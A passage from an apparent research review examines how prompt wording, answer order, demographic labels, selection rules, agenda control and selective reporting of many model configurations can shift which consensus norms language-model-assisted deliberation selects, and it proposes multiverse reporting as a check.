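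The low correlation suited Boehmer and colleagues, who wanted an independent check. For an organizer, it means that two prompts can look equally accurate but produce different judgments of individuals, so an accuracy score can't settle which to use. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because ten votes per person is not much data. The prompts also differ in several ways, so the result can't be attributed to any one phrase.

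### Answer order and scale labels

A question about how important religion is can list its answers from "very important" to "not at all important" or in reverse, as in an example from *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). The order shouldn't matter, but models may favor answers near the top or bottom of a list. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answers for half of its simulated responses, and the average response moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the abortion pilot's scale, that would be 1.2 levels, which is more than GPT-4o's average error. However, the model was Phi-3-mini, which is tiny by current standards, and the researchers suspect its size is one reason for the strong effect.

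Larger and newer models seem steadier, with exceptions. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tested models' own verdicts rather than their predictions about people, found that answer order mostly had little effect and that changing which letter stood for which verdict had none. The main exception was GPT-5 mini, which moved up to 23.3 percentage points toward the last option on yes/no questions, but 15.8 points toward the first option when it restated its view openly. An organizer therefore can't correct for order by assuming that a model always favors the top or the bottom of a list. Running each query in both orders and averaging the results is safer, though it doubles the number of queries.

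*QSTN* (2025) describes software that automates such checks. It can reverse the answers, switch between letters and numbers, remove a "don't know" option, and add or remove a midpoint. The labels on the pilot's scale were lopsided, with only "very poorly" and "poorly" unfavorable and "well" at the midpoint. Fish and colleagues chose them so that participants could distinguish between statements they broadly agreed with. A balanced scale would leave fewer levels for those distinctions. To switch to one, an organizer would have to change the survey as well as the prompt, because participants and the model use the same labels.

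### First person, third person or interview

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), Lutz, Sen and colleagues sampled 47 earlier papers and found three common ways to assign a persona. A prompt can address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), describe someone in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or imitate an interview in which the person has already answered questions about their gender and race. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a third-person description keeps more analytical distance but may make the model play the role less fully.

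Lutz and colleagues compared the formats on five open models, using 100 Pew questions and eight groups defined by race and gender. They measured how far each group's simulated answers were from its real ones. For the best model, OLMo-2-7B, the average distance was 0.14 with either a direct prompt ("you") or a third-person prompt ("a person"). It fell slightly, to 0.12, with an interview that stated gender and race explicitly. Random answers scored 0.25. When the prompt conveyed the person's background only through a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez", all three formats scored 0.14.

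Fish and colleagues' prompt resembles an interview because it presents questions with the participant's answers. This is mildly reassuring, but the interviews in this experiment contained only demographic facts.

### Stereotyping from demographic labels

A demographic label is evidence about a person's opinions. If a prompt describes a participant as conservative, the model can use what it learned about conservatives in training, and its prediction may well improve. But the model can also give the label too much weight. Suppose a conservative participant writes an essay in favor of strict rules for chatbots, while the label suggests opposition to them. A model that relies too heavily on the label will predict a low rating for a norm this person would support.

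There is good evidence that models given only a person's demographic labels overestimate how much those labels predict the person's opinions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave two Claude and two Llama models the demographic profiles of real respondents to the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to about 67% in the simulated answers. The models exaggerated the influence of demographics for nearly every combination of question and group, and the more capable models did so at least as much as the smallest one.

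Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. No model beat the best simple baseline at predicting individuals, and on the World Values Survey the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. The researchers stress that these results apply only to prompts that describe people by their demographics.

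A label can also push a prediction in the wrong direction. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated Korean citizens with a human survey and tested whether the simulation could identify which of two groups favored a position more. The simulation picked the right group in 49 of 110 comparisons and the wrong one in 51, with ten ties. Where the real difference exceeded five percentage points, it was right in 14 comparisons and wrong in 19.

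*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that asking a model directly how a group's answers are distributed generally gave better predictions than simulating the group's members one at a time. The greedy rule, however, requires predictions of which members would approve of a norm. If the model assigns everyone their group's typical view, the predictions leave out people who disagree with their own group. A norm that appeals to a minority in each party may then seem to have no supporters, even if it has enough across the parties to deserve a place on the slate.

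*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of labels against people's stated views. In it, nine small open models predicted whether each of 5,775 users of a debate website would agree with a new proposition. The table gives the models' average score on a measure that weights "agree" and "disagree" equally, so guessing scores about 50.

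| Information in the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5 |
| Demographics | 56.0 |
| Earlier stances | 56.5 |
| Both | 57.8 |

Adding demographics to the earlier stances usually helped a little, but in some categories it lowered accuracy, as one would expect if labels sometimes override better evidence. In politics, stances were no better than demographics, which counts against the idea that a person's own views always make the label redundant. Malone and colleagues didn't single out users whose stances contradicted their labels, so they didn't test overriding directly. Nobody seems to have run the simple experiment of giving a model the same essay with and without a conflicting label.

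Fish and colleagues' prediction prompt has no field for age, sex or party, which avoids the most obvious form of the problem. Participants can still mention their background, and the summaries used to write new statements have an entry for it. A model might also infer a participant's group from their writing style. Fish and colleagues suggest that summaries may reduce bias from style, but the prediction prompt uses the original text, and summarizing it would risk losing the participant's hedges.

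### The average or the most likely answer

The pilot's prompt asks for the participant's most likely rating, but Fish and colleagues use the probability-weighted average. The two methods can produce different slates from the same probabilities.

In the six-person example, suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to p3 rating norm A at 5 and 40% to a rating of 1, while all its other predictions are certain and correct. If the organizer uses the most likely answer, A's third-best rating is 5 and A wins the first place, as before. If the organizer uses the average, p3's predicted rating is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, which puts A behind B and C, whose third-best ratings are both 4. A then misses the slate however the procedure breaks ties. The average gives the wrong result here because p3's true rating is 5. If the true rating were 1, the most likely answer would be off by four levels and the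 average by only 2.4.

Averages also depend on the numbers attached to the labels. Suppose a participant is certain to rate one statement "excellently" (5) and equally likely to rate another "well" (3) or "exceptionally" (6). The averages are 5 and 4.5. If the organizer renumbers "exceptionally" as 10, the second average rises to 6.5 and the order of the statements reverses, although the labels keep their order. Stretching the scale therefore makes no difference when ratings are known, but it can when uncertain ratings are averaged.

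The two methods give the same result when a model is almost certain of every answer. In the experiment by Lutz and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B assigned more than 99.9% probability to a single option in 88% of cases. Real groups are rarely so unanimous. The model was good at finding the majority view, but its predicted distributions were further from the real ones than random answers were. Averaging such probabilities gives almost no indication of how unsure the model should be.

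In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) advise against using token probabilities at all. They generated 32 million responses to US and German political surveys with ten open models and eight ways of extracting an answer. They also reversed the answer options and replaced their text with letters, then measured how well the resulting answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 when they read the answer from the probabilities of the first word or symbol, 0.60 when they asked the model to write out a probability for every option, and 0.74 when they made it output one valid option.

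This is a serious warning about the pilot's method but doesn't refute it. Ahnert and colleagues scored individuals using the most probable option, so they didn't compare that approach with using the average. Restricting the first word to valid options raised agreement to 0.53, so some of the trouble came from models that began with something other than a valid answer. GPT-4o's predictions in the pilot were also accurate, which would be surprising if its probabilities were badly distorted. An organizer using another model would have to check again.

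### Whether rich personal text solves the problem

Essays and example ratings seem to leave the model little need for stereotypes, provided the text is about the topic. If they also make small changes of wording matter less, most of the problems above become irrelevant. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that personas built from people's behavior in unrelated areas rarely did better than a single demographic attribute. They worked better when they drew on enough behavior and matched the people being simulated. Malone and colleagues' models had an average of about 16 earlier stances per user, many on unrelated subjects, and gained only six points over having no information.

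The pilot's accuracy also supports the reply, but it may overstate how well the method works. Participants rated two of the five example statements, both in favor of legal abortion, very similarly (a correlation of 0.88). For 200 of the 500 predictions, the model predicted the rating of one of these statements from a prompt that included the rating of the other. A new norm about chatbots may have no such similar statement among the examples.

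High accuracy with one prompt also doesn't show that another prompt would give the same ratings. In the Bowling Green test, the two prompts gave different results even though both contained the participants' own comments. Example ratings might have brought the results closer together, but those participants supplied none. Fish and colleagues don't report testing their prompt with parts removed or reworded, and no experiment seems to vary only the number of example ratings. It is therefore plausible but unproven that detailed personal text makes predictions stable as well as accurate. Fish and colleagues have published their participants' full responses, so anyone could repeat the 500 predictions, changing one part of the prompt at a time, and see how often the slate changes.

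## Generating, filtering and selecting the statements

Even with perfect predictions, an organizer has to decide which statements go into the pool and how the ratings determine a winner. Many of these decisions look technical and have no obviously right answer, so an organizer who dislikes the likely winner can often find a reasonable procedure under which another statement wins.

### From essays to a pool of candidates

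In the abortion pilot, GPT-4o began the pool of statements by summarizing each participant's answers. Each summary listed the aspects of abortion that mattered most to the person, the details and examples they mentioned, and their background, with an overview of two or three sentences. Fish and colleagues left out the example ratings so that the new statements wouldn't lean toward the examples. Anything missing from a summary can't influence the wording of a statement, but it can still affect the predicted ratings, which use the original answers.

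The procedure groups participants by their scores on only 50 points drawn at random from these summaries, so two people who disagree sharply about something will look alike if none of the points mentions it. A subject that few people raised is unlikely to be drawn. An organizer could write the 50 points itself, which would look tidier but let it choose which disagreements count.

Some of the resulting groups have *n*/*k* members and together cover everyone not yet represented. Four others have five or ten members, formed around randomly chosen participants. Fish and colleagues expect these small groups to produce more specific statements because their members have more in common. An organizer who used only large groups would probably get blander candidate statements.

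The composition of groups matters even more if a process combines them in stages. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the Habermas Machine could serve 1,000 residents by seating them at 100 virtual tables of ten. It would look for common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. They consider this more transparent because participants could inspect the statements at every level. If every level simply followed its majority, 216 people could determine the final statement, provided they sat six to a table at six tables in each of six clusters. The Habermas Machine doesn't follow majorities that strictly, and random seating would make such an arrangement very unlikely, but an organizer who assigned seats after reading the essays could create it on purpose.

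The writing prompt also involves choices. Fish and colleagues tell the model to maximize the agreement of a group's least satisfied member and to avoid anything a member fundamentally disagrees with. A prompt that told the model to keep a popular demand despite one objection would produce sharper norms. The output also varies between runs. In a test on 50 random samples of 80 participants, a single statement written for a group of ten came close to the highest possible score about half the time, but some statements scored poorly. The best of four almost always scored well. GPT-4o predicted the ratings, so the test doesn't show directly how participants would have rated the statements.

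The Habermas Machine's developers prevented exact duplicates among its candidate statements but did nothing else to make them diverse, so all 32 could be variations on one compromise. Tessler and colleagues now recommend that the candidates reflect the range of opinions in the group.

Organizers may also supply the first ideas themselves, as Grossi (2026) notes in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, a review of the algorithms that online deliberation platforms need. On Polis, where participants still vote, software also chooses which ideas each person sees, since nobody can read them all. Ideas present from the first day have more time to collect votes than those participants submit later.

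### Filters and ties

In early tests, Fish and colleagues got some statements that took no position and only observed that abortion is a sensitive subject. They added a filter to remove such statements, though it removed none in the pilot. Few people would object to that filter, but a similar-sounding filter against norms that are "impractical" or "too vague" gives whoever applies it a veto over which statements stay in the pool.

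In the six-person example, suppose a filter removes norm A as impractical, while the ratings are accurate and the slate still has two places. B and C now tie in the first round, each with a third-best rating of 4. If the tie-break favors C, p4, p5 and p6 leave and B takes the second place. If it favors B, p4 leaves together with two of the four people who rate B at 4. For five of the six ways to choose those two, B also wins the second place, and for the sixth it ties with C. Whether C appears on the slate can therefore depend on the tie-break.

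Both slates would pass a fairness check limited to the filtered pool, but neither satisfies BJR when the check includes A, because p1, p2 and p3 all rate A at 5 or more and the other norms at 4 or less. An auditor would need to know what the filter had removed to detect this.

Fish and colleagues let the procedure break ties arbitrarily. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, prefer the opinion with fewer near-duplicates. In their example, three people choose two opinions. One person approves only of x, another of x and y, and the last of y and z. A greedy procedure based on BJR can return either x and y or x and z. Their tie-break always gives x and z, which overlap less. Another organizer could just as reasonably prefer x and y, which have four approvals in total, compared with three for x and z.

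The organizer must also decide when two opinions count as near-duplicates. Hafid and colleagues compare how participants vote on the two opinions, and in their experiments they treat the pair as near-duplicates unless more than 80% of participants vote differently on them. This cutoff is so loose that two opinions can count as near-duplicates even when most participants vote differently on them.

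### The rule alone can decide

Now suppose all three norms are back in the pool, the predictions are accurate and the organizer wants a single winner. The table gives each norm's score under four rules.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals, counting ratings of 5 or more | 3 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Most approvals, counting ratings of 4 or more | 3 | 5 | 3 | B |
| Best lowest rating | 1 | 2 | 1 | B |
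| Best minimum approval across two age groups, counting ratings of 5 or more | 0% | 0% | 25% | C |

On the abortion pilot's scale, 4 means "very well" and 5 means "excellently". An organizer could defend either as the cutoff for approval, but the choice determines whether A or B wins.

The last rule is a form of bridging, which favors statements with support in every group. The example assumes that p4 and p6 are over 50 and the other four are younger. Nobody over 50 approves of A, and nobody younger approves of B. One of the four younger people and one of the two older people approve of C, so it wins. If the organizer instead compared p1, p2 and p3 with the other three, all the norms would score zero. The organizer can therefore influence the result of a bridging rule by choosing which groups to compare.

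Slate size can also reverse the result, since the greedy rule returns B for a slate of one but A and C for a slate of two. A larger slate also lowers the size a group must reach to deserve a statement. With 100 participants, a group of 15 deserves one on a slate of ten but not on a slate of five.

Fish and colleagues treat the size as fixed. If several sizes are acceptable, they suggest producing a slate of each size and keeping the one that fits the participants best. This is sensible, but the organizer then has to choose how to measure fit.

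### How the rules compare on real opinions

Hafid and colleagues tested several selection rules on opinions about protest that US participants had submitted to Remesh. The opinions answered six questions, each with 105 to 307 participants. Each participant had voted on only a few opinions, and the other votes were predictions, as they would be in a consultation that uses an extrapolator. The researchers counted a predicted probability of approval above 50% as an approval.

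The researchers called two of the questions controversial because more than 20% of participants approved of none of five randomly chosen opinions. The table summarizes the results for those two questions. JR stands for justified representation, the older condition that BJR modifies, and DiverseBJR is the researchers' own rule.

| Rule | What it favors | Result on controversial questions |
|---|---|---|
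| Engagement | Opinions with the most approvals | No better than random selection at giving people an opinion they approve of |
| Bridging | Opinions with the best minimum approval across political groups | Consistently better than engagement, with the broadest agreement across groups |
| Diversity | Opinions that cover the full range of views | Usually the best coverage and little repetition, but no guarantee of proportional representation |
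| JR and BJR | Opinions that large groups deserve | Many fewer people left out when the slate is very small |
| DiverseBJR | As BJR, but with less overlap | Usually the fewest people left out on slates of two or three |

No selection rule did best on every measure. Selecting by engagement did badly because the most popular statements often appeal to the same people. An organizer who wanted to leave out a sizable minority could choose the most popular statements, and the method would appear democratic.

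On the other four questions, when five opinions were picked at random, fewer than 5% of participants approved of none of them. The choice of rule can't change representation much when almost any slate represents almost everybody, so an organizer presumably gains most from choosing the rule when people disagree.

A fairness condition can also leave much of a slate undetermined. Hafid and colleagues cite earlier work in which one or two opinions on a slate of eight were typically enough to satisfy JR. They filled the remaining places at random, but an organizer could fill them with its favorites and still truthfully claim that the slate satisfies JR. BJR leaves less freedom because every statement must represent an equal share of participants.

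The researchers repeated most of the comparison on data from the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly in the UK. The data covered 174 groups of five people with five opinions each, and participants had voted on all the other opinions in their group. The results were similar, except that the most popular opinion represented people best when the slate had only one place. Groups with so few opinions have little need for a slate, however. Both tests used existing data, so neither shows how participants would react to the slates in a live consultation.

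### Agenda control

Political scientists use the term agenda control for power over which options a group considers and in what order. In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved that someone with this power can lead a group from any option to any other through a series of majority votes, unless some option can withstand a majority vote against every other. His proof assumes that the options differ along two or more dimensions, such as how long a chatbot keeps conversations and how readily it refuses requests, and that people prefer options closer to their own ideal.

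The table illustrates the idea with three people's ratings of four drafts, each of which the group compares with the one before.

| Draft | First person | Second person | Third person | Vote against previous draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | – |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | Wins 2–1 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 | Wins 2–1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Wins 2–1 |

Each new draft wins its vote, yet everyone prefers draft 1 to draft 4, the last one. An organizer who controls the agenda can avoid holding a vote between those two.

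The theorem has demanding conditions. If the options differ along only one dimension, such as how many months a chatbot keeps data, the middle voter's preferred option would not lose a majority vote to any other, so no agenda can lead away from it for good. To exploit the theorem, the agenda-setter must know everyone's preferences, be free to propose anything and decide when voting ends. The voters must also judge each pair of options on its merits. If they can see where the series of votes is heading, they may vote against a draft they like to stop it.

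A language model makes some of these conditions easier to meet. Discriminative queries estimate everyone's preferences, and a generative query can write a proposal for whichever majority the organizer needs next. The model predicts how people would rate a statement, not how they would vote if they knew what came next, so the predicted votes include no defense against later proposals. The organizer could also search for a favorable series in private before announcing any procedure. Prediction errors limit this strategy, since a narrow majority in the model's predictions may not exist among the participants.

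The greedy rule and the Schulze method compare the whole pool at once, so an organizer who controls only the order gains no advantage. The Habermas Machine comes closer to McKelvey's setting because it revises a winning statement after critiques. However, participants themselves ranked the revised statements and then chose between the first winner and the revised one, which would prevent the outcome in the table. A longer series of revisions would need the same safeguard.

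Control over the pool still matters under the greedy rule. Suppose the organizer of the six-person consultation wants B on the slate of two. Its model writes a new norm, D, which p3, p4 and p5 rate at 6 and everybody else rates at 0. D's third-highest rating is 6, so it takes the first place, and its three supporters leave. Among p1, p2 and p6, the lowest rating is 2 for B, 1 for A and C, and 0 for D, so B takes the second place.

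The final slate is D and B instead of A and C, although nobody changed their mind about the original norms and the model made no mistake. The slate still satisfies BJR. The organizer couldn't have got a norm that nobody liked onto the slate, because D needed three enthusiastic supporters to win. But by choosing which three people to please, the organizer also chose who was left to decide the second place.

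For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a vote in which participants would judge the slate alongside statements that other participants have proposed. The slate would stand only if none of those statements revealed a violation of BJR. This check is useful because the organizer doesn't choose the rival statements, but it works only if some participant has proposed a statement that the neglected group would support.

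### Minority views and input order

Many organizers will want a summary of what everyone said, either as a report or as material for writing candidate statements. In the largest test of such summaries, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from US participants, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tariffs, vaccination and tipping. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then judged a model's summary by how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

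The researchers used these judgments to train DeliberationJudge, a small language model that scores a summary from one person's point of view. Its scores correlated with people's own at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model tested. They then used it to assess summaries by 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries were worse at representing the participants who said it did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for the question about tariffs and about 0.02 for the question about how AI had changed people's lives. The larger gap is about two thirds of a point on the five-point scale that participants used.

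A wider test used software to identify unusual opinions on all ten questions. The average gap was 0.036, about 34 times the gap between randomly chosen groups. The gap varied only from 0.031 to 0.040 across the models tested, so an organizer probably couldn't fix the problem by switching between them.

The pattern is consistent, but it rests on scores from a judge that agrees only moderately with people. We would also expect some gap even in a fair summary, since giving views space in proportion to their support means describing rare views in less detail. People may also be wrong about whether they are in the minority. The findings are good evidence that unusual opinions lose detail in summaries, but they don't establish how much of this loss is unfair.

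The evidence on input order is less worrying. In an appendix test, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini and a Qwen3 model summarize lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, and found no consistent advantage for comments near the beginning or the end. This result doesn't support the warning in their abstract that models are biased by the order of the opinions. An organizer would therefore probably gain little by putting favored opinions first. The test compared positions within a list, so it doesn't show whether shuffling the same comments would produce a different summary.

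The Habermas Machine showed the opposite imbalance. According to Tessler and colleagues, its first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the versions revised after participants' critiques gave the minority more weight than its size warranted. This doesn't contradict the findings on summaries, because the tasks were very different. The groups had at most five members, so even a lone dissenter made up at least a fifth of the group, whereas the summaries had to cover up to 1,000 opinions. People who dislike a draft probably also have more to say in a critique than people who are happy with it.

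Tessler and colleagues note that organizers could also design the aggregation rule to amplify minority voices. Whether they should is a political question, but holding a round of critiques may already have a similar effect. An organizer who wants to hear less from dissenters could skip that round and cite a lack of time.

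## Trying many configurations and reporting one

An organizer can run a set of essays through one model and prompt, look at the winning norms, change something and run the same essays again. If the organizer publishes only the last run, readers see one reasonable procedure and one result. They can't tell how many other procedures the organizer tried or which norms those produced.

Statisticians call this freedom to choose among defensible methods "analyst degrees of freedom". Researchers must decide, for example, which data to exclude and how to measure each variable. If they decide after seeing the results, they can often get the finding they want. The best-known example of this is p-hacking, in which researchers vary an analysis until its p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect) falls below 0.05, the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

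An organizer can do this in good faith. If the first slate of norms looks odd, they may keep rewriting the prompt until the norms look sensible. If "sensible" means close to what the organizer expected, the search favors the organizer's views. *When AI Analysts Disagree* describes 73 teams of human researchers who tested one hypothesis about social policy on the same data and disagreed even on the direction of the effect. In another case, 42 teams analyzed one immigration dataset, and their estimates differed along ideological lines. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave that dataset to AI agents with assigned beliefs, and the agents reproduced 72% of the ideological gap.

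Language models make it easy to try again. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) warned that researchers could "prompt hack" by rewording a prompt until they liked the answer. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) adds that such searching can become routine and largely invisible. Boehmer and colleagues say their method doesn't require tuning slate size, clustering or prompt wording for each new dataset. This removes one excuse for changing the settings after seeing a slate, though an organizer could still change them.

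### How quickly the options multiply

A configuration is one complete choice of model, prompt, settings and selection rule. An organizer who considers four models, five prompts, three ways of describing participants, three ways of summarizing their answers and two voting rules would have 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 360 configurations to choose from. Varying the filters, answer order or slate size would add more, and allowing two slate sizes would by itself double the count.

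Now suppose that each configuration has a 10% chance of making a given norm win, and that the organizer tries 20 of them. If the configurations are independent, the chance that at least one produces the norm is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

Real configurations are correlated, because they process the same essays and the models learned from much of the same text. If all 20 always agreed, the chance of finding at least one that favors the norm would stay at 10%. If the 20 consisted of four independent models with five prompts each, and the prompts never changed the winner, the chance would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. In all these cases, an average of two of the 20 configurations favor the norm, but positive correlation makes the organizer more likely to find either several or none. An organizer can reduce the correlation by trying configurations that differ as much as possible.

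*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) provides some evidence on how strong the correlation is. The researchers ran 11 configurations on 20 models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in two tasks with no real effect to find. In one task, a model read a person's food diary for two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories about half the time, and the researchers counted a false effect if the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs.

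About 24% of the usable combinations of model and configuration crossed that line, but 15 of the 18 models with usable answers did so under at least one configuration. When a configuration crossed the line on one model, it did so on the next model released 27% of the time, barely above the overall rate. The correlation was stronger in the other task, in which models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were machine-written. In that task, 12% of combinations gave a false effect, rising to 26% when the same configuration had given one on the previous model. The line in the diary task was low enough that chance could explain many of the crossings, so real differences between configurations may be more correlated across models than that task suggests.

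### Simulated survey answers

Cummins tested how much a few choices matter in survey simulation. His first study used data from 85 people who had completed two psychological scales, one on how far they believed that people get what they deserve and one on their gut feelings toward Black and white Americans. He had nine models predict their answers, and he varied the temperature (how random the output is) or the reasoning effort, how much demographic information the model received, and whether it received the questions together or separately. This made 252 configurations.

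He then checked whether the simulated data ranked the participants correctly, reproduced the spread of their answers and recovered the correlation between the two scales. The rankings were poor throughout, with correlations to the true rankings from −0.24 to 0.40 on the first scale and from −0.29 to 0.22 on the second. The real correlation between the scales was 0.26, while the simulated ones ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest configuration used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave 0.24. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00.

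The human figure is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. Cummins therefore repeatedly split the participants in half and compared how well the simulations and one half of the participants predicted the correlation in the other half. The typical errors were similar, at 0.24 for the human data and 0.26 for the simulations. On average, 45% of the configurations beat the human data in a given split, but at least one did so in 99.7% of splits. Someone who chose a configuration after seeing the answer could therefore almost always present a simulation that seemed better than real people.

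Also, no configuration was best for every purpose. Those that ranked participants better on the first scale tended to be worse at recovering the correlation between scales. The configuration that most often beat the human data on that correlation had no demographic information, so it had no basis for telling participants apart. An organizer could thus choose the measure of accuracy that favors its preferred configuration.

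In his second study, Cummins reexamined an influential 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues, who had used GPT-3 to predict one survey answer from a person's other answers. This task is closer to a discriminative query than predicting from demographics alone. He applied 66 alternative configurations to 500 respondents from a 2016 US election survey. For each configuration, he measured how strongly every pair of answers was associated in the simulated data, then correlated these strengths with those in the human data. A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulation reproduced the pattern of associations perfectly, though it could still mispredict individual answers.

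Only 53 of the 66 configurations produced enough usable answers, partly because some models refused to predict a person's gender, age or race. Among these, correspondence ranged from r = .23 to .84, with a median of .58. The original paper's data scored .72. When Cummins left out gender, age and race, all 66 configurations were usable and the range widened to .01 to .86. Depending on the configuration chosen, a researcher could have reported that simulation works well or that it hardly works.

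### Text annotation

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied text annotation, in which a model sorts texts into categories and researchers analyze the labels. They replicated 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets, using 18 models and 199 prompts, with five to seven prompts per task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared each conclusion with the one that human labels supported. A typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

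To estimate the risk in ordinary use, they calculated how often a randomly chosen configuration would lead to a wrong conclusion. Their measure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant effect in the human labels. The error rate was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. They then calculated how often someone searching on purpose could find at least one tested configuration that gives a particular wrong conclusion.

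| Wrong conclusion | GPT-4o, average over prompts | At least one tested configuration |
|---|---|---|
| An effect where human labels show none | 26% | 94.4% |
| No effect where human labels show one | 32% | 98.1% |
| An effect in the opposite direction | 4% | 68.3% |

The 94.4% figure fell to 69.7% when the researchers allowed only the seven best models. Those models gave a false effect about 27% of the time, and each task had at least 35 combinations of model and prompt. If the combinations had been independent, practically every null hypothesis (one with no significant effect in the human labels) would have yielded a false effect in at least one of them. The actual 69.7% is roughly what four independent tries would produce. For all 18 models, the equivalent is eight or nine tries from at least 90 combinations. Correlation between the combinations thus removes most of the apparent choice,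 but enough remains to produce a false effect for most null hypotheses.

Human labels can be wrong, and an effect can exist without being significant in a sample, so there is reason to discount these numbers somewhat. The first objection has become stronger since the study came out. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three doctoral students label the same texts from 14 political science studies. On the tasks where people agreed more, average agreement between the students was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between models and students was 0.47–0.64 for every model except the oldest. The models disagreed with one another mostly about texts that also divided the students.

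Some of what looks like model error is therefore ambiguity in the text or the instructions. Conclusions drawn from the labels may still be unstable. Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which their human annotators disagreed, though many tasks had only one annotator per text, and found no relation between human agreement and the risk of a wrong conclusion. Ambiguity also gives an organizer more room to choose. If an essay on personalization never mentions deleting chat histories, several predictions of how its author would rate a norm about deletion will be defensible.

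### What carries over to choosing norms

Both studies show that defensible configurations can give different results from the same data, and that someone who sees the results first can exploit this. Neither study involved selecting consensus statements, so their percentages don't apply to that task. In particular, 94.4% isn't the chance that an organizer can get the norm it wants.

In a large dataset, a small systematic labeling error can push a result across a hypothesis test's fixed threshold. A norm, however, has to beat other norms, and under the greedy rule enough people must be predicted to rate it highly, so a norm that nearly everybody opposes in their essays would presumably lose under every plausible configuration. A consultation also gives the model people's own words, which Cummins's first study lacked.

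Unlike the researchers in these studies, the organizer may be content with any of several norms, and it can vary the candidate statements and the voting rule as well as the predictions. The risk is probably greatest in close contests. Baumann and colleagues found false effects in close to 70% of cases when the human labels fell just short of significance. The nearest equivalent here is a norm that barely makes or misses the slate, and an organizer with a strong interest in that norm could easily find a reason to change the prompt.

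### Reporting every plausible configuration

Researchers can counter selective reporting with a multiverse analysis, which runs every plausible version of an analysis and reports all the results. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) points out that analyses that take little effort encourage selective reporting but also make this remedy practical. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* proposes summarizing the results with an m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis would support a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If a consultation's organizer announced a norm that won under only 9 of 360 equally plausible configurations, the equivalent of the m-value would be 2.5%.

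The six-person consultation provides a small example. The table applies three selection rules to its accurate ratings and to the predictions of the model that overrates B and underrates A by one point.

| Selection rule | Accurate ratings | Slanted predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule, two places | A and C | B and B |
| Best lowest rating | B | B |
| Most ratings of 5 or more | A | B |

B wins a place in four of the six configurations, A in two and C in one. An organizer who published only one configuration could therefore make any of the three norms look like a winner. The full table shows the disagreement, but counting configurations doesn't resolve it, since three of B's four successes come from the slanted model. The share of configurations in which a norm wins a place shows how much its success depends on the organizer's choices, and is not the probability that the public supports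 it.

Nobody seems to have done this with data from a real consultation, though the responses that Fish and colleagues published would be enough to start. Researchers would list the plausible configurations, run the whole process under each and report how often each norm reached the slate. They would need to run each configuration several times to avoid mistaking random variation for the effect of a changed prompt.

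The main difficulty is that different configurations produce different statements. "Users should be able to delete their data" and "Chatbots must offer a deletion option" should probably count as the same norm, but a rule that lets users see their data should not. People who don't know which configuration wrote a statement could do the matching. A simpler first stage would give every configuration the same pool of, say, 30 statements. If the configurations use summaries only to write statements, as in the pilots, all 360 would need only 60 sets of predictions (4 × 5 × 3), because both voting rules can use the same ratings. For 100 participants, that is 180,000 predictions, far fewer than the 13 million labels that Baumann and colleagues collected. In a second stage, each configuration would write its own statements.

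The result would still depend on who draws up the list. An organizer could pad it with near-identical prompts that favor one norm, or leave out the model that gives a different result. Some choices are also hard to foresee. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), an earlier study used a fixed list to classify 1,120 items from analyses by AI agents, and about a third didn't fit. One decision missing from the list changed an analysis's conclusion. Grouping the results by model and prompt would at least expose padding, and agreeing on the list before anyone sees a slate would limit cherry-picking.

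### Larger models and human ratings

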